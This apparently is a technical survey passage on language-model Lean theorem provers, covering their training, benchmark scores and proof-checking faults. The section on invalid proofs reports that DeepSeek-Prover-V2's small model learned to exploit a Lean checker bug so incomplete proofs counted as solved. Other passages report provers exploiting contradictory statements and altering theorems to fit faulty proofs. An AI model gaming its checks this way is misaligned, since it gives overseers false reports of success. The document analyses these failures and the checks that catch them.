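The large model needed less compute than the small one to reach high scores. With 32 attempts per problem, it scored 82.4% on MiniF2F, slightly more than the small model did with 8,192. The small model used about 170 times as many tokens, so even if each of the large model's tokens took 96 times as much compute, in proportion to its parameters, the large model would still have used less in total. But better training could make up for size. Within months, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 scored higher on MiniF2F than the 671B model.

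### Kimina-Prover's reconstructed reasoning

*Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a prover built from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B. The team collected complete Lean proofs and informal proofs of the same theorems, then had general-purpose models write the reasoning that connects them, which produced about 20,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning mixes ordinary language with fragments of Lean, so the model tries out pieces of code before it writes the final proof.

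This method can use any theorem that already has a proof, and the plan will fit the proof because it is written afterward. But a model given the finished proof is unlikely to include false starts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its plans before the Lean proofs existed, so the plans had to be good enough for another model to complete. No experiment compares the two kinds of reasoning on models of the same size with the same later training.

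In each round of reinforcement learning, Kimina-Prover made eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Baksys (2025) confirmed in *Kimina Prover Preview*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that training used only whether the final proof was accepted and ignored Lean's error messages.

An attempt also had to pass several format checks to receive any reward. These checks, listed in Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover-RL* (2025), rejected repetitive reasoning and excessive comments, and compared the tactics in the reasoning with those in the final code. A valid proof could therefore receive zero reward if it had little to do with the reasoning before it. DeepSeek's consistency reward served much the same purpose.

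Reinforcement learning taught the model some effective but inelegant habits. In the thread that Baksys opened, Mert Ünsal, another member of the team, said the model sometimes learned to enumerate cases. Asked for the smallest integer with some property, it might show that the property fails for every integer up to 68 and holds for 69, which can make the proof long without making it difficult.

### How Kimina's gains slowed

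In July 2025 the Kimina-Prover team released a stronger 72B model and two smaller ones trained on its outputs. The table combines the July scores from Numina and Kimi's *Kimina-Prover* (2025) with the Preview scores collected by Ren and colleagues. All scores are on the test half of MiniF2F.

| Model | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, 7B | 52.5% | 63.1% | 70.8% | – |
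| Preview, 72B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| July, 1.7B | 46.7% | 73.4% | – | – |
| July, 8B | 61.1% | 78.3% | – | – |
| July, 72B | 63.9% | 84.0% | 87.7% | – |

The two Preview models score almost the same with one attempt, but the larger one leads by 5.8 points with 32 attempts and by 7.1 with 1,024. As with DeepSeek's models, the gap grows mostly over the early attempts.

Numina and Kimi wrote that their earlier models gained a roughly constant amount with each doubling of attempts, whereas the July model showed diminishing returns beyond 1,024 attempts. Their scores suggest that gains in both the 72B Preview model and the July model began to shrink before 1,024 attempts. The Preview model gained 3.2 points per doubling up to 32 attempts, 1.8 from 32 to 1,024, and 1.0 from 1,024 to 8,192. The July model gained 4.0 points per doubling up to 32 attempts and 0.7 after that.

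When the Preview model came out, the researcher Jason Rute suggested in the thread opened by Baksys that with enough attempts it might solve almost the whole benchmark, except theorems whose proofs were too long for the model to write out. His prediction was based on a steady gain with each doubling of attempts, which the later figures do not show. Part of the slowdown comes from the benchmark's ceiling, since the July model had only 30 problems left to solve after 1,024 attempts. *Compile to Compress* (2026), which tested Kimina and Goedel-Prover-V2, likewise describes direct generation on MiniF2F as nearly saturated.

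### Training on the test problem itself

To get past this point, Numina and Kimi continued training the July model with reinforcement learning on the problems it was trying to solve, with the help of lemmas (smaller theorems for use in a larger proof). They first had to teach it to use lemmas. When they placed one to three machine-written lemmas before a problem during ordinary training, the model rarely used them. So whenever the model had found proofs both with and without a lemma, they gave a higher reward to those that used one and penalised those that did not. The share of proofs using a lemma settled at 30–40%.

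The test-time system keeps a pool of candidate lemmas for each problem and scores them by how often they contribute to a proof. In each training round it does the following:

1. It builds ten versions of the problem. Six contain the highest-scoring lemmas, and four add between one and four others chosen at random.
2. The model attempts these versions and learns from the results.
3. The system drops any lemma whose score is still below 0.10 after 50 uses.
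4. If a theorem or lemma remains unproved after 128 attempts, another model writes new lemmas for it.

The last step also applies to lemmas, so a lemma can have lemmas of its own. To filter out false statements, the system uses a check from the first DeepSeek-Prover. It tries to prove the negation of every new lemma and discards the lemma if it succeeds. The lemmas are only suggestions, and the prover can finish without most of them, whereas one unproved subgoal in DeepSeek's sketches made the whole proof fail.

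One result was a 520-line proof of a problem from the 1969 IMO, with four layers of lemmas. The hardest part was showing that a sum of complex numbers is not zero. The numbers have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first is longer than all the rest put together and they cannot cancel it. This argument takes one sentence on paper, but it took 260 lines and two extra layers of lemmas in Lean.

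The full system scored 92.2%, solving 11 more problems than the model did with 1,024 ordinary attempts. It used up to about 42,000 attempts per problem, and Numina and Kimi say many of these went to unhelpful or redundant lemmas. They do not report what ordinary sampling would have achieved with the same budget. If ordinary sampling had kept gaining 0.7 points per doubling, it would have reached about 91.7%, though they expected little from further sampling. The long IMO proof is better evidence for the method than the overall score, because a single pass is very unlikely to produce a proof with that structure.

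### Smaller models and ordinary use

Very small models could learn much of what the 72B model had learned. In August the team released a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Numina and Kimi report that after training on the larger model's outputs, it scored 68.9% with 32 attempts, matching the 72B Preview model's score from April. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 71.3%. A 1.7B model improved from 73.0% to 76.2% after 48 hours of training on eight GPUs. For that run, the team removed problems that earlier models had solved more than half the time, duplicated hard ones, and had Google's Gemini write variants.

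The 7B Preview model also had room to improve. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's score at 32 attempts by 2.4 points, and a version that built Lean's feedback into the reasoning raised it by 5.3. The paper links the larger gain to the model's steep pass@k curve. A steep curve means that extra attempts still solve many new problems, which gives reinforcement learning successful proofs to make more likely.

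These scores come from competition problems, and the models were less dependable elsewhere. In *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025), one user asked the July model to evaluate a standard integral. The model found the right substitution in ordinary language, but repeated itself for about 60 pages when it tried to write the proof in Lean. Another user found that the smaller models sometimes looped on problems as simple as showing that 2n + 1 is odd. Bailey, a member of the team, had also seen such loops and considered them a general weakness of language models. Another participant blamed prompts that departed from the format used in training.

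## Invalid proofs and faulty problem statements

A prover in training earns a reward when software reports that Lean has accepted its proof. This reward can be wrong in two ways. The software may miss an error and count an invalid proof as a success, or the proof may be valid but the formal statement may differ from the problem its writer intended.

Even a few wrong verdicts can matter, because GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight. If the checker wrongly accepts one attempt at a hard problem, the invalid proof gets the same large advantage as a valid one would. If the statement is also false, it has no valid proof, so only invalid proofs can be rewarded.

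### DeepSeek's 13 extra solutions

Ren and colleagues reported that the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model solved 49 PutnamBench problems and that the 7B model, working without written reasoning, solved 13 others, for a total of 62. Their paper presented this as a skill the 7B model had discovered through reinforcement learning. The 7B model often used Lean functions for the sizes of finite sets, which the large model did not use, and the researchers thought this explained some of its extra solutions.

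Users of the Lean community's forum soon questioned DeepSeek's proofs. Wang Jingting pointed out that the two examples in the paper's appendix did not seem to prove anything difficult. Pietro Monticone tested both in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete. Monticone also found an incomplete proof among DeepSeek's published solutions to the validation half of MiniF2F.

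In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) summarised the users' finding that the fault was in Lean's front end, which reads code, runs tactics and reports messages, and not in the kernel. A certain combination of steps left a gap in the proof and stopped Lean from reporting an error. Lean never added the theorem to its record of proved theorems, and the kernel never checked it. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, said that V1.5's checking program relied on Lean's messages and that V2 probably used the same program. Such a program would count these proofs as correct. The fault affected Lean 4.12 and earlier.

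The functions for set sizes turned out to be part of the combination that triggered the fault. In at least some cases, therefore, the paper had described a way around the checker as a mathematical technique. Xin had not seen this behaviour in V1.5, so the prover probably learned it during V2's training.

It is less clear why the trick stayed so rare. Rute noted that it could have "solved" any problem, yet it appeared in only one of 439 published MiniF2F proofs. Another forum user, Leni Aniva, suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to become dominant.

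### What DeepSeek withdrew and what stood

Forum users rechecked all 439 MiniF2F proofs, and only one failed, a proof from the validation half. DeepSeek removed it, which lowered the number of validation problems solved from 222 to 221 out of 244. The main result, 88.9% on the test half, did not change.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, rechecked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, SafeVerify, and all passed. But two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made the problems much easier than intended. After Tsoukalas sent DeepSeek the corrected versions, the count fell to 47 of 657, which was still a record by a wide margin. Lin and colleagues also use this lower count. The checking fault did not cause the drop.

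The small model's 13 extra solutions are much less secure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that the model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. The combined total of 62 is therefore unreliable, as is the finding that the small model did better on PutnamBench without written reasoning than with it.

The revised paper also states that the large model's outputs did not show this behaviour. One forum user questioned this, because the withdrawn MiniF2F proof had appeared in a table of problems credited to the large model. However, the table's validation results include problems that DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover solved together during training. The withdrawn proof was for one of those problems, so the small prover may well have written it.

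### Which checks would have caught the fault

Rute compared several standard checks, with the following results for the invalid proofs.

| Check | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file | Compiles the code and reports any errors | Missed them |
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms behind a theorem | Caught them, because the theorem did not exist |
| lean4checker | Has the kernel recheck every theorem Lean recorded | Missed them, because Lean had not recorded the theorem |
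| Comparison with a reference file | Confirms that the required theorem is present and unchanged | Caught them |

None of these checks is enough alone. While investigating the dispute, Thomas Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19 that could make `#print axioms` list no axioms for a theorem with a gap in its proof. Building the file still produced an error, so running both checks would have caught the gap.

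SafeVerify combines several of these checks. It has the kernel recheck the submission, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and compares each theorem with a reference version. The comparison also catches proofs that change what a statement means. When a forum user redefined square root notation so that Lean appeared to prove √2 = 2, SafeVerify reported that the theorem did not match the original.

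SafeVerify's developer recommended using the strictest possible checks during training as well as for the final scores, since a prover will keep using any exploit that earns a reward. This can take a lot of compute, because one round of expert iteration can produce millions of proofs to check.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports a similar problem with a small search-based prover trained from scratch. Lean REPL, the widely used program that passed the prover's code to Lean and returned Lean's responses, accepted some invalid proofs. Kripner and Straka describe a correction, and they verified all of the prover's proofs independently by exporting them as standalone Lean code.

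### The ProofGate audit

In 2026 Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited the published proofs of three leading provers. They used four checks:

- They inspected the axioms that each proof relied on.
- They scanned the code for banned tactics.
- They searched for counterexamples by testing the negation of each statement.
- They scored how closely each formal statement matched the original problem.

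The axiom check covered 438 MiniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72B Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and all of DeepSeek's proofs passed the strictest version of the check. DeepSeek first released 439 proofs and later removed an invalid one, so the audit probably used the corrected set.

Eleven of Kimina's proofs failed the strictest version because they used `native_decide`. This tactic runs a compiled program and accepts its result, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The proofs may still be correct. Excluding them would lower Kimina's score from 80.7% to 76.2%, though the model might have found other proofs if the researchers had banned the tactic.

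Yang and colleagues could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because the files released as its MiniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Outsiders can run the open model, but they cannot recheck the proofs behind its published scores.

The matching score flagged about 33 of the 217 test problems DeepSeek had solved (15.2%) as mistranslated. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in another project, ReForm. But two methods can give similar overall rates and still flag different problems. The matching score measures how similar two texts are, so it could easily miss an error that depends on a small detail of Lean.

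### Faults in the kernel

The kernel had worked correctly in the DeepSeek case, but Lean's developers fixed two serious kernel faults in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, exploiting this fault required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept an invalid proof. The fault did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

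The second fault was worse. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, that contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. The developers released a fix within an hour, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that this fault could make the kernel accept any theorem, even when the user checked it with comparator. An independently written checker called nanoda did not share the fault but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers makes it less likely that a false theorem will pass by accident, but doesn't guarantee protection against someone looking for weaknesses in both.

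In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault outside the kernel. The fault made a nonsensical proof look correct in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a method for reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

These faults probably had little effect on the 2024 and 2025 benchmark scores, because ordinary competition proofs rarely contain the unusual definitions or malicious programs needed to trigger the two kernel faults. The risk grows when a prover can write its own definitions and programs.

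### Statements that do not mean what they should

A proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong statement. Lean users discussed an example from MiniF2F's test set in Rute's forum thread *ProverBench* (2025). The original problem gives an equation involving the fourth root of 11, written in the formal statement as 11^(1/4). Lean treated 1/4 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, the problem's assumption became 1 = 1/5, which is impossible.

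DeepSeek-Prover-V2 received credit for this problem by proving the contradiction, which added 0.4 points to its score. Kimina-Prover did not solve it. The company Harmonic had already fixed the statement in its own version of MiniF2F, and the Kimina team corrected theirs after Zhu reported the error. Ren and colleagues' revised paper includes a similar case from CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, in which their model exploited contradictory assumptions.

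Other statements are correct but harder than the original. One MiniF2F problem involves solving an equation with nested fractions. Division by zero is undefined in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean it gives 0, so the prover must handle extra cases that a student could ignore.

Rute suspected that MiniF2F contained more false statements than contradictory ones. In that case, a corrected version could raise a prover's score even if the prover had not improved. Harmonic's corrected version had not caught on because it changed which problems were in the validation and test halves.

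DeepSeek's own benchmark, ProverBench, had many more errors. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of its 325 problems used `axiom`, which tells Lean to assume a claim without proof. One problem concerned a particular linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but its axiom applied this condition to every linear function T. The zero function violates the condition, so a prover could use the axiom to prove anything. Another user, Niels Voss, found errors in each of the first three problems he examined. The large model's score of 59.1% on ProverBench is therefore hard to interpret.

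### How mistranslation creates a false ceiling

Lin and colleagues examined a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier training set and found that more than 80% were mistranslated. That figure applies only to the unsolved problems, where the share of false ones grows because a prover removes correct problems as it solves them but can never solve the false ones.

Suppose that a set contains 100 statements, 25 of which are false.

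| Share of true statements solved | Statements solved | Statements unsolved | False share of unsolved statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 25% |
| 60% | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 63% |
| 92% | 69 | 31 | 81% |
| 100% | 75 | 25 | 100% |

A prover can solve at most 75 statements in this set. A researcher who did not know that some statements are false might conclude that the training method had reached its limit, when the prover had solved every provable statement.

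The first Goedel-Prover solved about 57% of its translated statements. If 80% of the 711,800 unsolved statements were unprovable, it had solved about 87% of the provable ones. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because some mistranslated statements are still provable. Under the same assumption, another round of 16 attempts per unsolved statement would include about 9 million attempts at unprovable statements.

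False statements limit benchmark scores. Ten of them in MiniF2F's test half would cap the score at 95.9%. Seed-Prover later solved 243 of the 244 problems (99.6%), so the version it used contained at most one unprovable statement. But a high score doesn't rule out statements that are too easy.

Automatic filters catch only some of these errors. The first DeepSeek-Prover's tests for false statements and contradictory assumptions cannot detect a true statement that formalizes the wrong problem. Both tests can also miss errors if the prover is too weak to find the necessary proof. Tsoukalas found the two faulty PutnamBench statements by reading DeepSeek's proofs alongside the informal proofs, which works only for problems a prover has solved.

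Human review gets harder as the mathematics becomes more advanced. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to Xena, the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it.

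## Goedel-Prover-V2 and graded synthetic problems

The first Goedel-Prover improved whenever its makers translated another batch of human-written problems into Lean, but most of the new proofs were for problems it could already solve. For Goedel-Prover-V2, released in July and August 2025, Lin and colleagues began generating problems once progress on human-written ones had stalled. They aimed for problems at the limit of the prover's ability.

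Goedel-Prover-V2 creates synthetic problems by extracting unfinished goals from failed Lean proofs and by asking a general-purpose language model for easier or harder variants of existing problems. Unlike some other systems, it does not train the model that writes the problems.

### Problems from failed proofs

A failed proof often contains smaller claims that are worth proving separately. For example, an attempted proof that x⁴ + 1 ≥ x³ + x for every positive x might fail at the intermediate claim that x ≤ x². The tactic `extract_goal` turns the unproved claim and its assumptions into a separate theorem. Lin and colleagues added such theorems and their negations to the training problems.

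```
theorem extracted (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : x ≤ x^2 := by sorry

theorem extracted_neg : ¬ ∀ (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x), x ≤ x^2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h (1/2) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h1
```

The first theorem is false because ½ is larger than ¼. The second is true, and the proof here uses ½ as a counterexample.

The negation has to cover the assumptions as well as the conclusion. Reversing only the inequality would give the claim that x > x² for every positive x, which is also false, since it fails at x = 2. With the full negation, exactly one statement in each pair is true, so even a mistaken step can produce a valid training problem.

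DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also trained on subgoals, but it used a much larger general-purpose model to plan them. Goedel-Prover-V2 takes its subgoals from the prover's own failed proof attempts.

### Easier and harder variants

The second method uses Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and adjusts the difficulty according to whether the prover has solved the original problem:

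1. Qwen3-32B solves the original problem in ordinary language, which gives it some context for writing new ones.
2. If the prover failed on the original, Qwen3-32B writes simpler problems based on the main steps of its solution. If the prover succeeded, it writes at least ten harder variants.
3. A translator turns each new problem into Lean twice. A smaller Qwen model judges each translation three times, and the majority verdict decides whether it matches the problem. At most one translation survives.
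4. Qwen3-32B judges each surviving statement four times for correctness and difficulty.
5. A program removes exact duplicates.

The prompt for harder variants suggests changes such as replacing cos x with 1 − 2 sin²(x/2), turning a real variable into a complex one, or adding a non-negative term to an inequality. Some of these make a proof longer without requiring a new idea. Lin and colleagues asked for all the variants in a single response because requesting them one at a time tended to produce near-copies.

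The filter discards a statement as too easy only if all four judgements agree, so it rarely discards a valuable hard problem. If a statement is judged false, its negation goes into the training set instead. This check takes much less compute than having the prover make many failed attempts, though it discards some valid problems.

The method depends heavily on the translator. Lin and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 translations by Claude Sonnet 4 that included written reasoning, then improved it by expert iteration. It successfully translated 228 problems, compared with 161 for Kimina's translator. The reasoning may not fully explain this lead, because the new model has 32 billion parameters and Kimina's has 8 billion, according to Goedel-LM's web page for the model, *Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B*. The table on that page gives 226 successes rather than 228.

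The full recipe works, but Lin and colleagues did not train a version of the prover without the synthetic problems, so their results don't show how many points those problems added.

### Training in order

Both Goedel-Prover-V2 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, started from general-purpose Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The training had five stages:

1. The 7B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 attempted a large set of problems, and their correct proofs became the first fine-tuning data.
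2. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen models on these proofs.
3. They added examples of repaired proofs, made with the new models and the 671B DeepSeek model, and fine-tuned again.
4. The resulting models helped generate the synthetic problems, and fine-tuning continued on the new data.
5. Reinforcement learning followed, with half of its inputs asking for a complete proof and half for a correction of a failed one.

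The 8B model outperforms the 671B DeepSeek model on MiniF2F, but it was trained on the larger model's proofs, so its score also depends on the compute DeepSeek used to train that model.

The margin is also narrow, about five problems with 32 attempts per problem. Goedel-LM's *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B*, the web page for the small model, lists its score as 83.0% instead of 84.6% and describes this as matching the larger model.

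### One pass of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning stage went through its data once, with about 46,000 different inputs for the 8B model and 67,000 (64,000 according to an appendix) for the 32B model. The model attempted each input eight times, and Lin and colleagues capped the success rate at 75%, so they kept inputs with one to six successes.

To fill each batch of 128 inputs, Goedel-Prover-V2 sampled three times as many and filtered them. This required about 3,000 attempts per batch, many of which did not contribute to the update.

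The upper limit removes problems the model could still have learned from. Groups with one success and groups with seven produce equally strong updates, so dropping only the groups with seven shifted training towards harder problems.

The filter uses a small sample of attempts, so luck partly determines which problems it keeps. If attempts are independent, a problem that the model solves half the time has a 96% chance of passing the filter. The chance is 34% for a problem it solves 5% of the time and 19% for one it solves 90% of the time.

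Lin and colleagues found that problem difficulty strongly affected training, whereas several variants of GRPO gave similar results. This finding and the Kimina team's removal of easy problems both suggest that the choice of problems matters more for Lean provers than the exact update formula.

### Averaging two models to restore variety

To counter the loss of variety that lowered pass@32 late in training, Lin and colleagues averaged the parameters of the trained model with those of the base model:

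```
θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ
```

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters of the base model, θ for those of the trained model, and α for the weight given to the trained model. If a parameter was 2.0 in the base model and 3.0 after training, an α of 0.8 sets it to 2.8. The averaged model keeps most of what the trained model learned and regains some of the base model's variety in outputs. Averaging requires no further training, and Goedel-Prover-V2 uses it after the later fine-tuning stages and again after reinforcement learning.

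In the paper's formula, α is the weight of the trained model, but in the description of the experiment it is the weight of the base model. The formula's definition is almost certainly the intended one, because the discussion of the results equates a lower α with a larger share of the base model.

The experiment applied model averaging to the models after 60, 80 and 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with α set to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. More training steps consistently raised pass@1. Pass@32 levelled off for complete proofs but kept rising when the model could correct its proofs, perhaps because earlier training stages had included few good examples of correction.

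A larger share of the base model lowered pass@1. Pass@32 was highest at an intermediate value of α, where the attempts were varied enough without losing too much accuracy. The best share of the base model is therefore smaller for a single attempt than for 32.

### The sampling curve

The table gives the two models' scores on MiniF2F's test half without self-correction, and the gain from each doubling of attempts.

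| Attempts per problem | 32B score | Gain | 8B score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.1% | – | 84.6% | – |
| 64 | 89.8% | 1.7 | 86.1% | 1.5 |
| 128 | 90.5% | 0.7 | 86.5% | 0.4 |
| 256 | 91.0% | 0.5 | 87.0% | 0.5 |
| 512 | 91.6% | 0.6 | 87.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,024 | 91.8% | 0.2 | 87.9% | 0.5 |
| 2,048 | 92.0% | 0.2 | 88.5% | 0.6 |
| 4,096 | 92.2% | 0.2 | 89.3% | 0.8 |
| 8,192 | 92.2% | 0.0 | 90.2% | 0.9 |

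The 32B model solved about ten more problems, a gain of 4.1 points, when given 256 times as many attempts. Around four of the ten came from the first doubling of attempts, and the last doubling added none.

Nineteen problems remained unsolved after 8,192 attempts each. Some may still be within reach, since a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts would have about a 92% chance of failing all 8,192. But if many of the 19 had success rates of around one in ten thousand, the last doubling of attempts would probably have solved some of them. Doubling the attempts again is therefore unlikely to help much.

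The 8B model's gains, by contrast, grew over the last three doublings of attempts. It added 2.3 points between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts, compared with 0.4 for the 32B model. The 32B model's lead widened from 3.5 points at 32 attempts to 4.2 at 512, then shrank to 2.0 at 8,192. The 8B model was still solving problems that the 32B model had solved with far fewer attempts.

Those late gains take a lot of compute. The 8B model reached 90.2% with 8,192 attempts, while the 32B model scored 90.5% with 128. If attempts are about equally long and the compute per attempt is proportional to model size, the 8B model used 16 times as much compute for a slightly lower score.

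A few of the solved problems are easier in Lean than in their original form. Lin and colleagues found at least three olympiad problems in MiniF2F whose formal statements are weaker than the originals or do not match them. One original problem asks for the value of a recursively defined function at (4, 1981), but the Lean version only requires a proof of the rule linking each value f(4, y) to the next. To avoid such errors, they built MathOlympiadBench, a set of 360 problems with statements checked by people.

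### Pythagoras-Prover's three tiers

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on Goedel-Prover-V2 much as it had built on DeepSeek's prover. They used Goedel-Prover-V2's translator to make formal statements and its 32B model to prove them, then trained 4B and 32B provers, also starting from Qwen3.

They sorted their problems into three tiers of difficulty.

| Tier | Source | Candidates | Verified by Lean | Success rate |
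|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Simplified versions of failed medium problems | 331,069 | 262,247 | 79.2% |
| Medium | Problems from general maths collections | 852,641 | 239,824 | 28.1% |
| Hard | Variants of competition problems | About 1.32 million | 338,683 | 25.7% |

To create the easy tier, Leang and colleagues sorted the errors in failed proofs into seven types. The most common, at 30%, was a tactic that could not carry out an algebraic step. Two Qwen models then received the failed proof and its error message, and wrote a simpler problem in ordinary language about the step that failed. This method serves much the same purpose as `extract_goal`, but it can also use failures caused by badly translated statements, because the models write a new problem.

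An existing prover had found every proof in this collection within a few attempts, so the "hard" label reflects the source of the problems more than the difficulty of those that were kept. One example from the hard tier concerns the smallest prime p for which p² + 144 is a perfect square. The formal statement already contains the answer, 5, so the proof only has to confirm that 25 + 144 = 13² and rule out 2 and 3.

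Leang and colleagues fine-tuned on the tiers from easy to hard, but they report no comparison with training on a random mixture. They limited each example to 8,192 tokens, dropping the written reasoning if it did not fit alongside the proof, and the whole example if the proof alone was too long. They write that this filtering improved the score, but in their table the 4B model scores 79.1% with filtering and 80.7% without, and the 32B model 83.2% with and 84.0% without, so either the text or the table's labels must be wrong.

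They reserved the original competition problems for reinforcement learning and again made eight attempts at each. They kept only problems with one to five successes, a stricter limit than Lin and colleagues used. A problem that the model solves 75% of the time would pass this filter 32% of the time, compared with 63% under the earlier rule.

The gains from this stage were "modest". Leang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model most of what it could learn from reinforcement learning. They also blame the reward, which gives only a single yes or no for a whole proof.

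### Training on proofs that Lean has not checked

The final stage of training used a much larger set of problems. Checking every new proof would have been slow and expensive, so Leang and colleagues did without it:

1. Another Qwen model rewrote each verified Lean statement in five ways. It made a simpler version, a more general one, a supporting lemma, a problem based on one step of the proof, and a reformulation.
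2. The prover, after reinforcement learning, wrote one proof for each new statement.
3. A program kept the proof if it referred to the intended statement, without asking Lean whether it was valid.
4. Fine-tuning continued on the surviving examples, together with verified proofs from reinforcement learning.

This gave about 2 million examples, roughly 2.5 times as many as in the original collection. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 of the unverified examples. At that rate, nearly 250,000 examples could be invalid.

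Invalid proofs may do less damage in fine-tuning than under GRPO, because each is only one example among millions. Checking proofs against the intended statement still mattered, because without that check the model learned to alter a theorem to fit a faulty proof.

The high acceptance rate also means the prover could solve most of these problems on the first attempt. On average, they were easier than the 75% limit Lin and colleagues had set for reinforcement learning. If they helped, they probably did so by adding variety rather than difficulty.

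With 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, the 4B model scored 79.1% after the first fine-tuning stage and 86.1% at the end, solving 17 more problems. The 32B model rose from 84.0% to 89.8%, or 14 more problems. Both gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning and the 2 million extra examples. If reinforcement learning added as little as the researchers say, most of the gain came from the extra data.

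They tested only these two points, so their results cannot show how the score grows with the amount of data. The first DeepSeek-Prover experiment is more informative about that because it trained models on five different amounts. It would also have been useful to compare the 2 million unchecked examples with a smaller number that Lean had verified.

Leang and colleagues used the same data to train a 4B diffusion model, which can fill in several parts of a proof at once instead of writing it token by token. It generated text 2.6 times as fast but scored only 63.3%. Training became unstable with examples longer than 4,096 tokens, and many reasoned proofs exceed that length.

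### A harder benchmark and a modified one

With 2,048 attempts per problem, the 32B Pythagoras model solved 93.0% of MiniF2F, two more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with 8,192 attempts. It solved only eight more problems with 2,048 attempts than with 32.

PutnamBench leaves much more room for improvement. The same model solved 48 of the 672 problems with 32 attempts, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. The number solved nearly doubled while the MiniF2F score rose by about three points over the same range of attempts, so the MiniF2F curve is flat largely because of that benchmark's ceiling. Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 43 problems with 32 attempts, and 86 with self-correction and 184 attempts.

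Leang and colleagues also made a benchmark by changing the problems in MiniF2F's test half. A language model wrote five variants of each problem, and the researchers kept the two that differed most from the original, for a total of 488. A prover that had memorised familiar problems should do worse on the variants. The table shows scores with 32 attempts.

| Prover | MiniF2F | Modified problems | Drop in points |
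|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |

They attribute the 4B model's small drop to its training on modified statements. But the 32B Pythagoras model had the same kind of training and lost slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2.

The Goedel figure also combines a MiniF2F score from Lin and colleagues with a score from a new run. Leang and colleagues' problem-by-problem counts imply that the 32B Goedel model solved 212 MiniF2F problems (86.9%) in their own runs, which would make its drop only 3.3 points. The same counts imply 83.2% for the 8B model, close to the 83.0% on its web page.

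The share of problems that all four Goedel and Pythagoras models failed rose from 9.0% on MiniF2F to 13.9% on the modified set. Some of the variants may be false. Leang and colleagues checked that each one compiled in Lean, but a false statement can also compile.

They also argue that the modified problems make strong provers easier to tell apart, because the two 32B models disagreed on 17 problems instead of 9. But the modified set is twice as large, so the disagreement rate barely changed, from 3.7% to 3.5%.

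## Repairing proofs from compiler errors

When a proof fails, Pythagoras-Prover starts from scratch, whereas Goedel-Prover-V2 can also use Lean's error messages to correct it. Repair is only worthwhile if it solves more problems than new attempts would with the same amount of computation. Some provers trained for repair have done this on hard problems, but models without such training often do worse than if they had started again.

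### From error message to new proof

An example in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* asks for a proof that an irrational number times a nonzero rational number is irrational. Slightly simplified, the model's first attempt was this:

```
theorem irr_mul (x : ℝ) (y : ℚ) (h : y ≠ 0) (hx : Irrational x) :
    Irrational (x * y) := by
  have hy : (y : ℝ) ≠ 0 := by exact_mod_cast h
  exact hx.mul_rat hy
```

Mathlib's theorem `mul_rat` already contains the result, but it needs a proof that the rational number y is not zero. The model had turned that fact into one about real numbers, and Lean rejected it. In shortened form, the message was:

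```
application type mismatch: hx.mul_rat hy
hy has type ↑y ≠ 0, expected y ≠ 0
```

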